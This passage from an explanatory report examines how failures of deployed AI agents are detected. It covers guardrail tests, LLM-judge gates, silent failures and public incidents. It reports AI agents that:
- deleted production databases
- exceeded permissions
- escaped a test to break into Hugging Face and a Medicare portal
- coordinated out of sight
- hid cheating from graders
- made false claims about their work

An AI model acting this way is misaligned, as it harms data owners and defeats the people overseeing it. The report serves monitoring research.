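|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 11.9% | 16.9% | 32.1% | 40.1% |
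| Written rules in the prompt | 11.7% | 18.6% | 44.0% | 46.9% |
| Enforced permission limits | 8.7% | 13.4% | 29.0% | 30.1% |

"Unwanted edits" here are changes to the body or documentation of a function that the agent should have preserved. Written rules barely affected them in smolagents and made them slightly more common in OpenHands. The enforced limits reduced them but could not eliminate them, because an agent with permission to change a file can still change the wrong part of it.

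Do and colleagues did not report how often the limits blocked a legitimate action. Agents followed their instructions slightly more often with the limits in place, so harmful blocking was probably uncommon. But instruction-following was scored by the judge with a kappa of only 0.37, and the researchers had set the limits by hand for tasks they knew well. A retailer could also set limits by hand for a predictable rule, such as a ban on refunds for another customer's order, but this would be harder for an agent whose tasks vary widely.

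A limit also has to cover every route to the forbidden action. In a separate test, Do and colleagues gave agents tools that could edit only one function at a time, but OpenHands agents could still make unrequested changes through the ordinary file editor or the command line.

These results for permission limits do not apply to content filters such as Bedrock Guardrails and Model Armor, because content filters have to classify text rather than apply a fixed rule to an action.

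### The best detector for each kind of failure

Concealment is the hardest of the five kinds of failure to test, because none of these studies labelled the agent's intent. Advani read the reasoning text of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the model with the most false successes, and found that its reasoning tended to conclude that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had. That looks more like a mistake than deliberate concealment, but reasoning text is weak evidence of a model's intent.

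| Kind of failure | Best detector in these tests | Main result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong content | Comparison with a correct answer, a tool result or a database | With the correct answers, a judge caught 42 of 43 wrong ones in *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* | Moderate with a reference; weak without one |
| Broken process | Code checks for missing answers, missing calls and malformed tool results | Checks on totals and necessary calls caught 93% of failures in Dubey's second set of runs, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs | Moderate, but from one researcher and narrow tasks |
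| Breach of instructions | LLM judge, with human review | The best judge agreed with annotators in 72% of runs, with a kappa of 0.37, in the test by Do and colleagues | Weak |
| Unauthorised action | Enforced permission limits, and a comparison of the system before and after | File comparisons found unrequested files in 79% of one agent's runs, according to Do and colleagues | Moderate for file operations; weak for other actions |
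| Concealment | None; a database check can expose a false claim but not the reason for it | No study labelled the agent's intent | Very weak |

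## What studies of running systems found

In a running system, unlike in a controlled test, somebody has to find the failures before anyone can study them, so the results depend heavily on who looked and how hard. Three detailed studies from 2026 cover two systems, a food-ordering agent and a personal assistant. In both, people found failures that the automated checks had missed. The studies show that this can happen, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens elsewhere.

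### A quality gate with no connection to its judge

Zhang and colleagues at Lumivate studied the company's ordering agent, which takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent searches a menu, fills a cart and places the order once the customer confirms. It is a live product, but the study used conversations that a program generated to stress the agent, not customer traffic. These covered 34 kinds of scenario, such as cancellations, large group orders and complicated dietary needs.

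An LLM judge marked each conversation as a pass or fail on three criteria: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. The judge could also note a suspected bug. Separately, a release gate gave each conversation a single pass or fail.

Reviewers then read the full transcripts and tool calls, and recorded a problem as a "pattern" only if it recurred. In one batch they confirmed nine patterns and, by the study's count, the gate had caught two of them (22%). With so few patterns, the true share could be from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the gate passed every conversation.

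Even the 22% may be too high. The conversations' numbering suggests that the smaller batch was part of the larger one, and the gate passed every conversation in the larger batch. The two catches therefore probably came from a separate log of the judge's low scores.

To find out why the gate had raised no alerts, Zhang and colleagues examined the judge's raw output for another set of 220 conversations. The judge had written a suspected-bug note on 125 of them.

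| Subject of the note | Notes | Filed under "brand voice" | Failed by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order confirmation | 105 | 104 | 0 |
| Contents of the cart | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Anything else | 11 | 8 | 0 |

The judge's three criteria did not cover cart mistakes, breaches of the confirmation rule, recovery from errors or safety, which together accounted for 15 of the 30 patterns that reviewers eventually confirmed. So the judge put 113 of the 114 notes about confirmation or the cart under "brand voice", where an engineer looking for ordering faults would be unlikely to check.

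The gate did not use the judge's scores or notes, so better filing would not have changed its results. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned no response or broke a fixed rule in the test code. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent returned no response. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent replied and the judge wrote a note about quality.

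The judge also missed some defects that depended on earlier messages, because it concentrated on the latest reply. In one scenario, the customer asks what is in her cart, mentions that she has just realised she is allergic to dairy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would check the cart for dairy first. To recognise a mistake here, the judge has to compare the allergy with the items added earlier. According to Zhang and colleagues, it was better at detecting faults visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language.

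The researchers propose adding the missing criteria and letting a bug note fail the gate. They have not tested this, and their data suggest it could cause many false alarms. The judge wrote bug notes on 57% of the 220 conversations, so a gate that failed every conversation with a note would have failed more than half of them. Two annotators separately labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output, and between them found defects in 16 (20%). If the two samples are comparable, about two-thirds of the judge's notes were on conversations in which neither annotator found a defect. Some of those notes may describe real defects, since each annotator missed at least one that the other found. But nobody has measured how often the judge writes bug notes on conversations without defects.

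Zhang and colleagues conclude that an automated judge can serve as a "regression floor", a cheap check for the return of known faults. (A regression is a fault that comes back after a fix, or a feature that stops working after a change.) But after engineers had fixed some of the early problems, reviewers confirmed 85 issues in a new batch of 160 conversations. Several were old faults that had returned, and the gate they studied missed these too.

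The percentages may not apply to real customers. The test program favoured long, complicated orders, which are the hardest for the judge, and a single analyst confirmed the 23 defects. The missing connection is stronger evidence, because anyone can verify it from the code and the logged verdicts, and real traffic would not have fixed it. A retailer could make the same mistake by scoring its refund agent for tone and helpfulness but setting alerts only for server errors.

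### Silent failures in a personal assistant

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures in a personal assistant that Wu designed and operates. A failure is silent if every automated indicator shows normal operation while it occurs. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac, uses models from eight providers and sends its results over WhatsApp and Discord. The study covered incidents from April to early June 2026. During that period, the assistant had 4,286 unit tests (automatic tests of small pieces of code) and 827 other automated checks, nearly all of which passed during most of the incidents.

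A person discovered about 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing something odd, such as a shallow digest or a missing report. Wu later set aside 30 minutes a week for this reading, with no coding allowed, and it kept finding more than the automated checks did.

Wu reports that the failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days, but also describes a nine-hour gateway outage. The 13-hour case began when the agent saved a "task complete" note in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The underlying software treated text in that file as an instruction to answer with a short acknowledgement code if nothing needed attention. The model answered every message with the code, which the gateway removed before delivery, so the user received nothing.

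In the 60-day case, macOS was blocking both the backups to an external drive and the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned empty results, which the diagnostic software recorded as normal, so each failed inspection looked like evidence that nothing was wrong.

### How an error message became a news story

One incident began with a malformed character and ended with a false report about Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

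1. A nightly job asked a language model to extract notable signals from about 290 notes. A later model call would combine the signals into a report.
2. Some text that the assistant had collected from the web contained a malformed character. The program failed while writing its request to the model and sent an incomplete one.
3. The adapter, which passes requests to model providers, rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
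4. The job's logging function printed this error to the same output stream as the job's results. The script collecting the results saved the error messages as if they were signals from the notes.
5. The next model call asked for themes across the saved signals. The model found error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
6. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as part of a routine digest.

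Every component worked roughly as programmed. Wu added several defences, the most important of which was a change of a few characters that sent log messages to a separate error stream. That change would have kept the error from reaching the model at step 5.

Standard tracing would probably have recorded the rejected request at step 3 as an error, so an alert on failed model calls might have caught the problem early. By step 6, the only visible symptom was a well-written false story. An LLM judge that read only the digest would have had little reason to doubt the story, but one that also received the saved signals could have seen that they were error messages.

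Wu calls this type of failure "fail-plausible" and found four examples. In another, the assistant stored a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model told the user to change a macOS security setting. Ordinary code produced one of the four without a model. When the model call for a weekly review failed, the code sent out some leftover headings as the review and recorded that the model had succeeded.

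### What the 70% figure can support

The 70% figure is an estimate, and Wu describes the shares as qualitative. It also applies only to failures that the automated checks had missed. The study included only incidents that reached the live system, went unnoticed for some time and ended in a full written analysis.

Suppose the assistant had 200 faults during the study, and tests caught 178 of them at once. If people found 15 of the remaining 22, the silent failures, they would have found about 70% of the silent failures but only 7.5% of all the faults. Wu does not report how many faults the tests caught, so the actual share of all faults that people found cannot be calculated.

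The study also covers only one operator, who was unusually attentive. Most customers do not spend half an hour a week inspecting a chatbot's answers. Wu classified the incidents with the help of Claude, Anthropic's model, which had also helped to build the system and write both the incident reports and the paper. No independent annotators checked the classifications. The study is good evidence that a heavily tested system can send out false reports without triggering an alert, but it gives little indication of how common this is.

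### Known failures and new ones

Wu also examined whether the assistant's automated audit could have caught the first 15 incidents. As it stood before each incident, the audit could not have fully caught any of them, though it might have given partial warning of two. After Wu added new checks, it could at least partly block 13 from recurring. The original audit missed 12 of the 15 because nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem.

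The zero partly reflects the same selection, because an incident the audit had caught in time would not have been silent. The 13 is more informative, though Wu judged whether each new check was good enough and included checks that covered only half the problem.

Fixing one instance of a fault was often not enough. Wu repaired a script that lacked an import (a line that loads code a program needs), and two days later an automatic editing tool introduced the same fault into eight other scripts. Wu reports that faults did not recur once an automatic scan checked the whole codebase for them, but the study ended only weeks later.

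### An automated reader

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), a follow-up, describes an "observer" meant to automate some of the reading that had caught so many failures. Every morning, it checks the assistant's recent output against five fixed rules based on past incidents. The rules flag problems such as error codes in text meant for the user, strong claims based on weak sources and repeated boilerplate. If a rule fires, an LLM judge reviews the text. The software discards any problem the judge reports unless the quoted evidence appears word for word in the text.

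Wu tested the rules on 14 examples. The rules caught all six known fabrications and flagged none of the four legitimate reports, but they missed all four new fabrications, which included an invented conference acceptance and an error described in ordinary words instead of a code.

Wu had written the rules with the six caught incidents in mind, so those catches are weak evidence that the rules would catch new fabrications. The rules did work on those incidents, since each known fabrication got through when Wu disabled the relevant rule. Four new fabrications are too few to estimate precisely what share of such cases the rules would catch in the long run, but it could plausibly be up to about half.

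This test left out the LLM judge, which might detect a fabrication that no rule describes. But in normal operation the judge runs only after a rule has fired, so a new fabrication that triggers no rule never reaches the judge. This avoids model calls on days when no rule matches, but it limits the observer to detecting failures that resemble old ones.

Many failures also produced no text that the observer could examine. Of the 24 incidents Wu had labelled by then, three produced exactly the kind of text it examines, and five more did so in part. The other 16 produced no relevant text because they involved problems such as a job that never ran or a gateway that had stopped. Even if the observer had judged the text perfectly, it could have caught at most a third of the incidents.

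### A quiet live trial

Wu ran the observer in the background before letting it affect scores and send alerts. On its first day, it wrongly flagged star ratings, which were legitimately repetitive. Wu fixed the rule, and the observer then flagged nothing for 26 days.

The observer then went into live operation and raised no alerts in 12 days of data. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, was therefore zero divided by zero. Wu reported it as undefined rather than 100%, having committed in advance to treating a quiet period as an absence of evidence. Nobody found a failure of the relevant kind during those 12 days either, so there may have been nothing to detect.

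By 5 October, the observer had added 56 more daily records without a verdict, but people had found new problems in the text it was supposed to monitor. On 18 August, the operator noticed that a nightly report contained a made-up label for the reliability of a source and gave a social media post too high a rating. The operator also noticed twice that a report had taken nearly all of its citations from a single month. The first repair had only moved the problem from one end of the archive to the other.

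None of the observer's existing rules could have caught these problems. Wu wrote an automatic check for each, so the observer should catch them if they return. As in the earlier audit, a person found the new failures first, and the automatic checks came afterward.

### Failures of the observer itself

The observer had ten silent failures of its own by the end of the study. For five days it examined three disabled jobs while its daily log recorded success. On another occasion, it read only the first 2,000 characters of a complete report and flagged the report as cut off because the excerpt ended mid-word. Its test suite also wrote fake failures into the live history for about two months.

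Some of these failures would have made the live trial meaningless. The setting that switched the observer to live mode initially had no effect, because the program never loaded the file containing it. Wu discovered this while checking the setting before using it. On the day of the switch, the observer added its verdicts to a list only after the software had used that list for scoring. The verdicts therefore did not affect the scores, although the observer reported that they did.

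People and code audits found nearly all of these problems. In one case, the operator investigated after the observer mentioned an outdated warning in its own critique. Wu recorded an eleventh failure in September, when an audit found that the observer had been reading only each day's last entry from sources that produced several a day.

The audits also found failures elsewhere in the assistant. One check reported that an audit log was intact even if somebody had deleted the whole log. An alert for the loss of all language models searched for a phrase that the monitored program never wrote. The alert passed its unit test because the test supplied the phrase.

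Another failure was discovered by chance on 28 September. Two jobs had been passing a note-saving program options it did not recognise. Each time, the program discarded the content, saved the name of the first option as the note and reported success. This happened 327 times over about five months, so the failure probably began during the first study, in which the longest recorded silent failure lasted 60 days. Studies of silent failures necessarily omit those not yet detected, which may also be the longest.

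### Seven failures at a larger scale

*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes seven kinds of failure from systems that handle about a billion events a day. Nobody can read everything such a system produces, and people mostly found the failures by comparing measurements or running special tests.

| What went wrong | How people noticed | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|
| A system matched a client to a similar but incorrect record, and later steps relied on it | Unusual spikes in later decisions | Several days |
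| A profile service returned old or incomplete data instead of an error | Comparison of service delays with changes in decisions | None given |
| Recommendations became repetitive | Audit of their variety | One to two weeks |
| The same access request received different answers through the website and the API | Paired test requests | None given |
| Explanations for correct risk decisions cited the wrong cause | Tests showed that changing the supposed cause barely affected the decision | None given |
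| Under heavy load, a system skipped useful data to meet its time limit | Comparison of delays with measures such as how often people overrode decisions | None given |
| A ranking system pursued clicks at the expense of useful content | Falling customer retention and internal reviews | Several weeks |

Several of these failures would be hard to recognise from a single trace. In the first, each step was reasonable given the incorrect record it had received. In the second, the logs showed no errors. The refund agent could fail in the same way if its order lookup timed out and returned an old record, because the agent would apply the returns policy correctly but use outdated order details.

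This evidence is useful for understanding how failures can hide, but not for estimating how often they do. Pandey does not name the organisations or give measurements from their systems. Some of the examples, such as the ranking system, look more like conventional machine learning than applications built on a language model.

Pandey also claims that standard metrics miss four of the seven failures and detect the others only partially or late. Most of these metrics are benchmarks or methods that compare text with a reference answer. Few deployers would expect them to detect a stale database record, so the claim has little bearing on modern monitoring products.

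The study's experiments use simulated data. In the one on repetitive recommendations, Pandey kept accuracy between 0.86 and 0.88 while sharply reducing variety. Bajaj cites the steady accuracy as empirical evidence that a metric can miss such a failure, but Pandey built that steadiness into the simulation. The simulation illustrates how a measure of variety can fall while accuracy stays level, but it doesn't establish that this happened in a real system.

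### When monitoring found the failure first

Automated monitoring can sometimes reveal a problem that nobody anticipated. *Failure Atlas*, by Vishal Pandey and Singh (2026), describes a case from a test of a gateway that sends requests to several model providers. (Mukund Pandey wrote the study of the seven failures.) The researchers ran hundreds of conversations at once and scored how consistently the model maintained its persona and remembered earlier messages. At busy times the scores fell for no obvious reason.

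The cause was a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of simultaneous operations. Two processes handling the same conversation would each read the history, add a message and save the result. Whichever saved last erased the other's message. The model then replied using a history that lacked that message, while every request returned status code 200 and response times looked normal.

The consistency scores exposed this fault although nobody had designed them to detect it. They measured something users would care about, and the researchers could compare busy periods with quiet ones. Engineers still had to work out what had happened, and a fault that erased one message a month would probably not have changed the average score. The scores also came from a stress test rather than customer traffic.

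A daily LLM critique of the output from Wu's assistant, introduced before the observer's rules, found some real problems, including a fabrication. Another automatic check looked for links that the assistant had analysed twice. It raised two false alarms but also correctly identified a bug in the list meant to prevent duplicates.

Monitoring is much better at finding outages and slow responses. Wu mentions an earlier study of 156 serious incidents in services that run language models, in which failures tended to appear as outages or slow responses. Pandey and Singh saw a similar problem when a provider briefly returned errors and 100 agents retried at the same fixed intervals. The retries exceeded the provider's rate limit, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. A count of failed requests would reveal a problem of that size.

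### Where the studies agree

The studies used different methods, but several of them allow a comparison between known failures and new ones.

| Study | Known failures | New failures |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The gate missed several old faults that had returned | The gate failed none of 100 conversations, in which reviewers confirmed 23 defects |
| Wu, first study | Added checks could at least partly block a recurrence of 13 of 15 incidents | Existing checks could fully catch none of the 15 |
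| Wu, follow-up | The rules caught six of six | The rules caught none of four, and people later found others |
| Pandey and Singh | Not tested | Consistency scores revealed lost messages in a stress test |

Wu's two studies, which cover the same assistant and so are not independent confirmation, both suggest that checks work much better on known failures. Dubey's laboratory runs suggest the same, since a purpose-built check worked far better on their natural failures than general monitors did. Dubey also planned a larger test on natural fabrications, but 175 runs produced only nine, one short of the minimum, so Dubey drew no conclusion about detecting them.

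The ordering agent is an exception because its gate missed old faults as well as new ones. Knowing about a failure helps only if somebody writes a check for it and connects that check to an alert. The gateway test is an exception in the other direction, showing that a broad measure of quality can reveal a new failure if the failure is common enough to affect the measure.

The studies also differ on what people should check. Zhang and colleagues rely on reviewers who read whole transcripts, while Wu found that reading finished reports was enough to spot many problems. In the large systems Pandey describes, people had to compare figures collected by separate teams, such as response times and customer retention. A retailer with a million refund conversations a month would probably need both reading and comparison. Its staff could read a sample of conversations and compare the number of refunds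 the agent promised with the number in the payment ledger.

Wu recommends that deployers deliberately cause failures they already know about to see whether the alert fires. In the assistant, this practice exposed 67 checks that had been running empty code for months and passing every time. The retailer could replay the kettle conversation with the payment error and see whether anyone receives an alert. A similar test on the ordering agent, using a conversation with a known cart error, would have shown that the gate did not read the judge's scores.

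## What published incidents show about discovery

Most failures that reach the public do so when a customer complains or a company later explains what happened, rather than through deliberate searches like those in the last section. In the business cases below, customers usually noticed the failure before the company did. In two well-documented cases involving OpenAI's own agents, evidence was in the logs for weeks before anyone understood it.

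### Customers who noticed first

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted a live production database, although Lemkin had told it not to change any code. According to NDTV, he also accused it of covering up bugs with fake data and reports.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the database. He wrote that it could in posts quoted by LatestLY, and Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself. Another customer might have believed the agent and given up. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, also wrongly refers to "permanent data loss".

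Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July with a post that began "We saw Jason's post." He promised a refund, a postmortem and a separation between development and production databases. The opening suggests that Replit learned of the deletion from Lemkin, though its own systems may also have recorded it.

Three months earlier, users of the coding tool Cursor were unexpectedly logged out. One of them emailed support, and an AI bot called "Sam" replied that Cursor allowed only one device per subscription. According to eWeek, users complained on Reddit, where co-founder Michael Truell then explained that there was no such policy. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* says that the reply reportedly led some customers to cancel. Truell later blamed the logouts on a change meant to make sessions more secure.

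The false policy was in an email, so Cursor presumably had a copy. But an LLM judge could have recognised the policy as false only by comparing it with Cursor's real policies. The email may also have delayed discovery of the logout bug, because a customer who believed the logouts were deliberate had no reason to report a fault.

Discovery was much faster at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that in April 2026 Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment when it found an access token in an unrelated file. The agent used the token to delete the production database, which Railway hosted. The deletion took nine seconds, and Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

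Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the deletion request carried valid credentials and that the company's API carried it out like any other. A chart of failed requests would therefore not have shown the deletion. Crane noticed it because the business could not operate without its database.

Fast discovery did little to limit the damage. Railway kept the backups in the same place as the database, so the agent deleted them too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy, and his customers spent Saturday serving people whose reservations had disappeared. Railway eventually recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab. Only a check before the deletion, such as a confirmation step or a token with narrower permissions, could have prevented the disruption.

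When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken. This list, which he calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the agent wrote it afterwards in answer to a question. Agents can also be confidently wrong about their own systems, as Replit's was about its rollback feature.

### When a deployer's own monitoring raised the alarm

First-hand accounts of a deployer's own monitoring catching an agent's failure are hard to find. *Anatomy of an AI agent incident* (Lathia, 2025) describes a string of incidents at Gradient Labs, which runs its own AI agent. An alert about memory usage, which engineers would measure for any software, revealed the incidents. The case shows that ordinary monitoring can lead engineers to a problem with an agent, but it is not evidence that automated quality scores can.

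An incident at Meta in March 2026 ended quickly, but how it ended is less clear. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers could access sensitive data they had no permission to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said that nobody had mishandled user data.

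The agent had only written a forum post, so even a complete trace of its work would have ended before the exposure began. To detect the exposure, Meta needed to monitor the system that held the data.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented incidents involve agents that OpenAI ran internally for training and testing, without many of the safeguards in its products. These incidents are still relevant to business deployments because OpenAI had far more logs, staff and expertise than most deployers, so a lack of resources is unlikely to explain its delays in discovering them.

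In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve the test's tasks. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, except the date of Hugging Face's own disclosure.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal software server, which later agents turn into a message board |
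| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the server fails, a second alert leads responders to discover that somebody has gained administrator control of it; they take it offline |
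| 7 July | Hacking tests resume on a rebuilt server |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |

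OpenAI's monitoring raised two alerts before the intrusion, and people investigated both. The responders found the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says its significance was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. In the formula for the refund agent, a failure counts as seen once somebody has read the alert. Here, people read the alerts and the tests continued, so a realistic estimate would also have to include the chance that the reader recognises the problem and acts on it.

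The third alert was partly luck, because it concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. During the investigation, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. If the agents had stayed out of OpenAI's systems on 19 July, the company might have taken much longer to discover its role.

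Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system in which a language model sorts through security telemetry to separate real signals from noise. The disclosure, published on 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so detection took at most five days. This is the clearest success for automated monitoring among these incidents, but detecting intruders is a different task from recognising a false answer or an agent's misuse of its own permissions.

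Guardrails also hindered Hugging Face's investigation. Its staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack with commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff had to switch to a model they could run on their own machines. The providers' dashboards may have counted the blocked requests as successful interventions.

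Most of what the public knows about the early warnings comes from OpenAI itself. According to Fortune (2026), it asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July only. That period begins after the first two alerts. Still, OpenAI's account is fairly candid. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from it that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some could have triggered an earlier response.

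OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI revised the monitoring with hindsight after the incident, and its report gives no false-alarm rate. An earlier alert would not have been enough, since staff had already received one two weeks before the breach. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and this change may matter more than the revised monitoring.

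### Medicare files and other late discoveries

In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the evidence only when it reviewed old records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public files.

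OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The record had therefore existed for up to eight weeks before anyone recognised what was in it. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, and its staff saw the email the next day.

The agency's own monitoring also missed the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

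OpenAI later published other cases. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, an article on a Romanian business site that draws on Fortune's reporting, counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's public list. Most happened in May or June 2026, but OpenAI identified or published them months later. In one, on 26 June, a model found somebody's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something its task required. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

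In another case on the list, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website after the site had blocked its first attempt. Another model marked some of the agent's answers right and others wrong but did not consistently flag the unauthorised access.

In the most recent incident on the list, from 6 October, a model that was supposed to verify results tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation, according to Financiarul. A deployer that relies on an LLM judge with access to tools would need to monitor the judge as well.

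### How long discovery took

The delays vary enormously, even among the few incidents with clear dates.

| Incident | Who discovered it | Time from action to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database deletion | The customer | Under 10 minutes |
| Hugging Face intrusion | The target | At most 5 days |
| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI, as the source | 9 days |
| Medicare files | OpenAI | Up to 54 days |
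| Medicare files | The Australian agency, from OpenAI's email | 84 days |
| Cryptocurrency payment | OpenAI | 67 to 96 days |

People noticed the database deletion quickly because they needed the database. The unauthorised reading of the Medicare files caused no disruption that would have alerted anyone. The refund agent's failures would also differ in how quickly people noticed them. A customer who never receives her £45 will probably complain within weeks, but the agent could look up other customers' orders for months without anyone complaining.

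OpenAI could investigate the Medicare case in August because it had kept detailed records from June. A deployer would have had nothing to search if it deleted its traces after 30 days, and little to read if it had never switched on content recording. The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* reports that OpenAI's review is costing more than $500,000 a day. Few deployers could afford a similar review, although most also have far fewer records to search.

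Chetan Arora, a software academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a system should treat an agent's attempt to get around a refusal as a warning sign. Such a rule might have caught the Medicare and hospital-bed cases, in which the agents tried another route after failing to get access. It would raise false alarms whenever an agent used a legitimate alternative, such as a second copy of a public document.

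Arora thinks that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss slow and persistent attempts, coordination between agents, agents changing their own logs, and the use of a permitted tool for an unintended purpose. This is expert opinion rather than a measured result, but two of the four fit the Hugging Face case. The agents coordinated with each other, at first with ordinary credentials on a server that OpenAI had permitted them to use. A scorer that examined one agent's trace at a time could easily have missed the pattern.

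### What a deployer can see of a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. OpenAI runs its own models, so it could search the chains of thought from millions of past runs. A deployer that accesses a model through an API usually has less to search, because the provider may return only a summary of the reasoning or nothing.

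The difference matters most for concealment. In the cryptocurrency case, the model considered in its reasoning whether it was allowed to use the wallet, and concluded that it could because it had found the details in public. A trace of the tool calls would show the payment but not this reasoning, and a summary might also omit it.

In another case on OpenAI's list, an agent downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and did not tell its evaluators. Database logs could reveal the download, and comparing them with the agent's report could reveal the omission. Without the agent's reasoning, a deployer would find it much harder to judge whether the omission was deliberate.

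OpenAI also found that some models tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders. The models said so explicitly in their chains of thought, which made the attempts easy to recognise. OpenAI reports that none of the observed attempts to alter the record of tool use changed the logs its monitors read. It also found little evidence that models tried to deceive human reviewers. But its search relied heavily on the reasoning text, so these findings are less reassuring about deception the models did not write down.

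Access to the full reasoning would therefore help a deployer, but other evidence is available without it. The retailer can still compare the refund agent's claims with the payment ledger, which would catch a false claim of a refund whether the model lost track of the payment error or concealed it.

A model's behaviour also depends on its surroundings, so test results from one setup can be a poor guide to another. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated its hacking test with the instructions and software it uses in its products. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A deployer's staged failures will also make a model look safer than it is in live use if the model can recognise the test and behaves better during it.

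### What case reports cannot show

Businesses have little reason to publish a failure that their monitoring caught early. Suppose monitoring catches 900 of 1,000 serious failures within an hour, and engineers fix them without announcing it. Customers discover 60 of the remaining 100, the press reports six of those 60, and nobody ever finds the last 40. The public would see the same six failures if there had been only 100 in total and monitoring had caught none. Published incidents can therefore show that monitoring sometimes fails, but not what share of failures it catches.

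Wu's public postmortems are a rare exception, though they too leave out the faults that automated checks caught immediately. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, relies mostly on public reporting, and METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

The number of published incidents also depends on how hard companies look. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that by late September OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them. OpenAI's public list has only 19 incidents, though one incident can affect several organisations. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of possible breaches. A company that never reviewed its old logs would have a much shorter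 list and could appear safer.

OpenAI's incidents are concentrated in May and June. Its agents may have behaved worse then, its staff may have searched those months more thoroughly, or later incidents may still be undiscovered.

The published delays probably understate how long discovery takes, for the same reason. A failure from June 2026 that takes a year to discover will not appear in any collection until mid-2027.

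## What model providers and tool vendors receive

When the refund agent falsely tells a customer that her refund is done, its model provider has already received most of the evidence that it isn't. The payment error was in the model's input, and the false claim was in its last response. But nobody at the provider has a particular reason to read that conversation, and by the time the customer complains, the provider may have deleted it or may never have stored it.

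The provider's copy is also less complete than the records a deployer can keep.

| Evidence | Model provider | Vendor of a hosted monitoring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message and agent's reply | Receives both | Receives both if the deployer records content |
| Payment error | Receives whatever text the application passes to the model | Receives `error.type` if the tool call has instrumentation |
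| LLM judge's score | Not attached to the original request | Stores it with the trace |
| Payment ledger and later complaint | Receives neither | Receives them only if the deployer links them to the trace |

If the refund function rewords the payment error, the model provider receives only the reworded version. If the retailer's judge runs on a second provider's model, that second provider processes the transcript and returns the verdict, FAIL, but handles the request like any other customer request.

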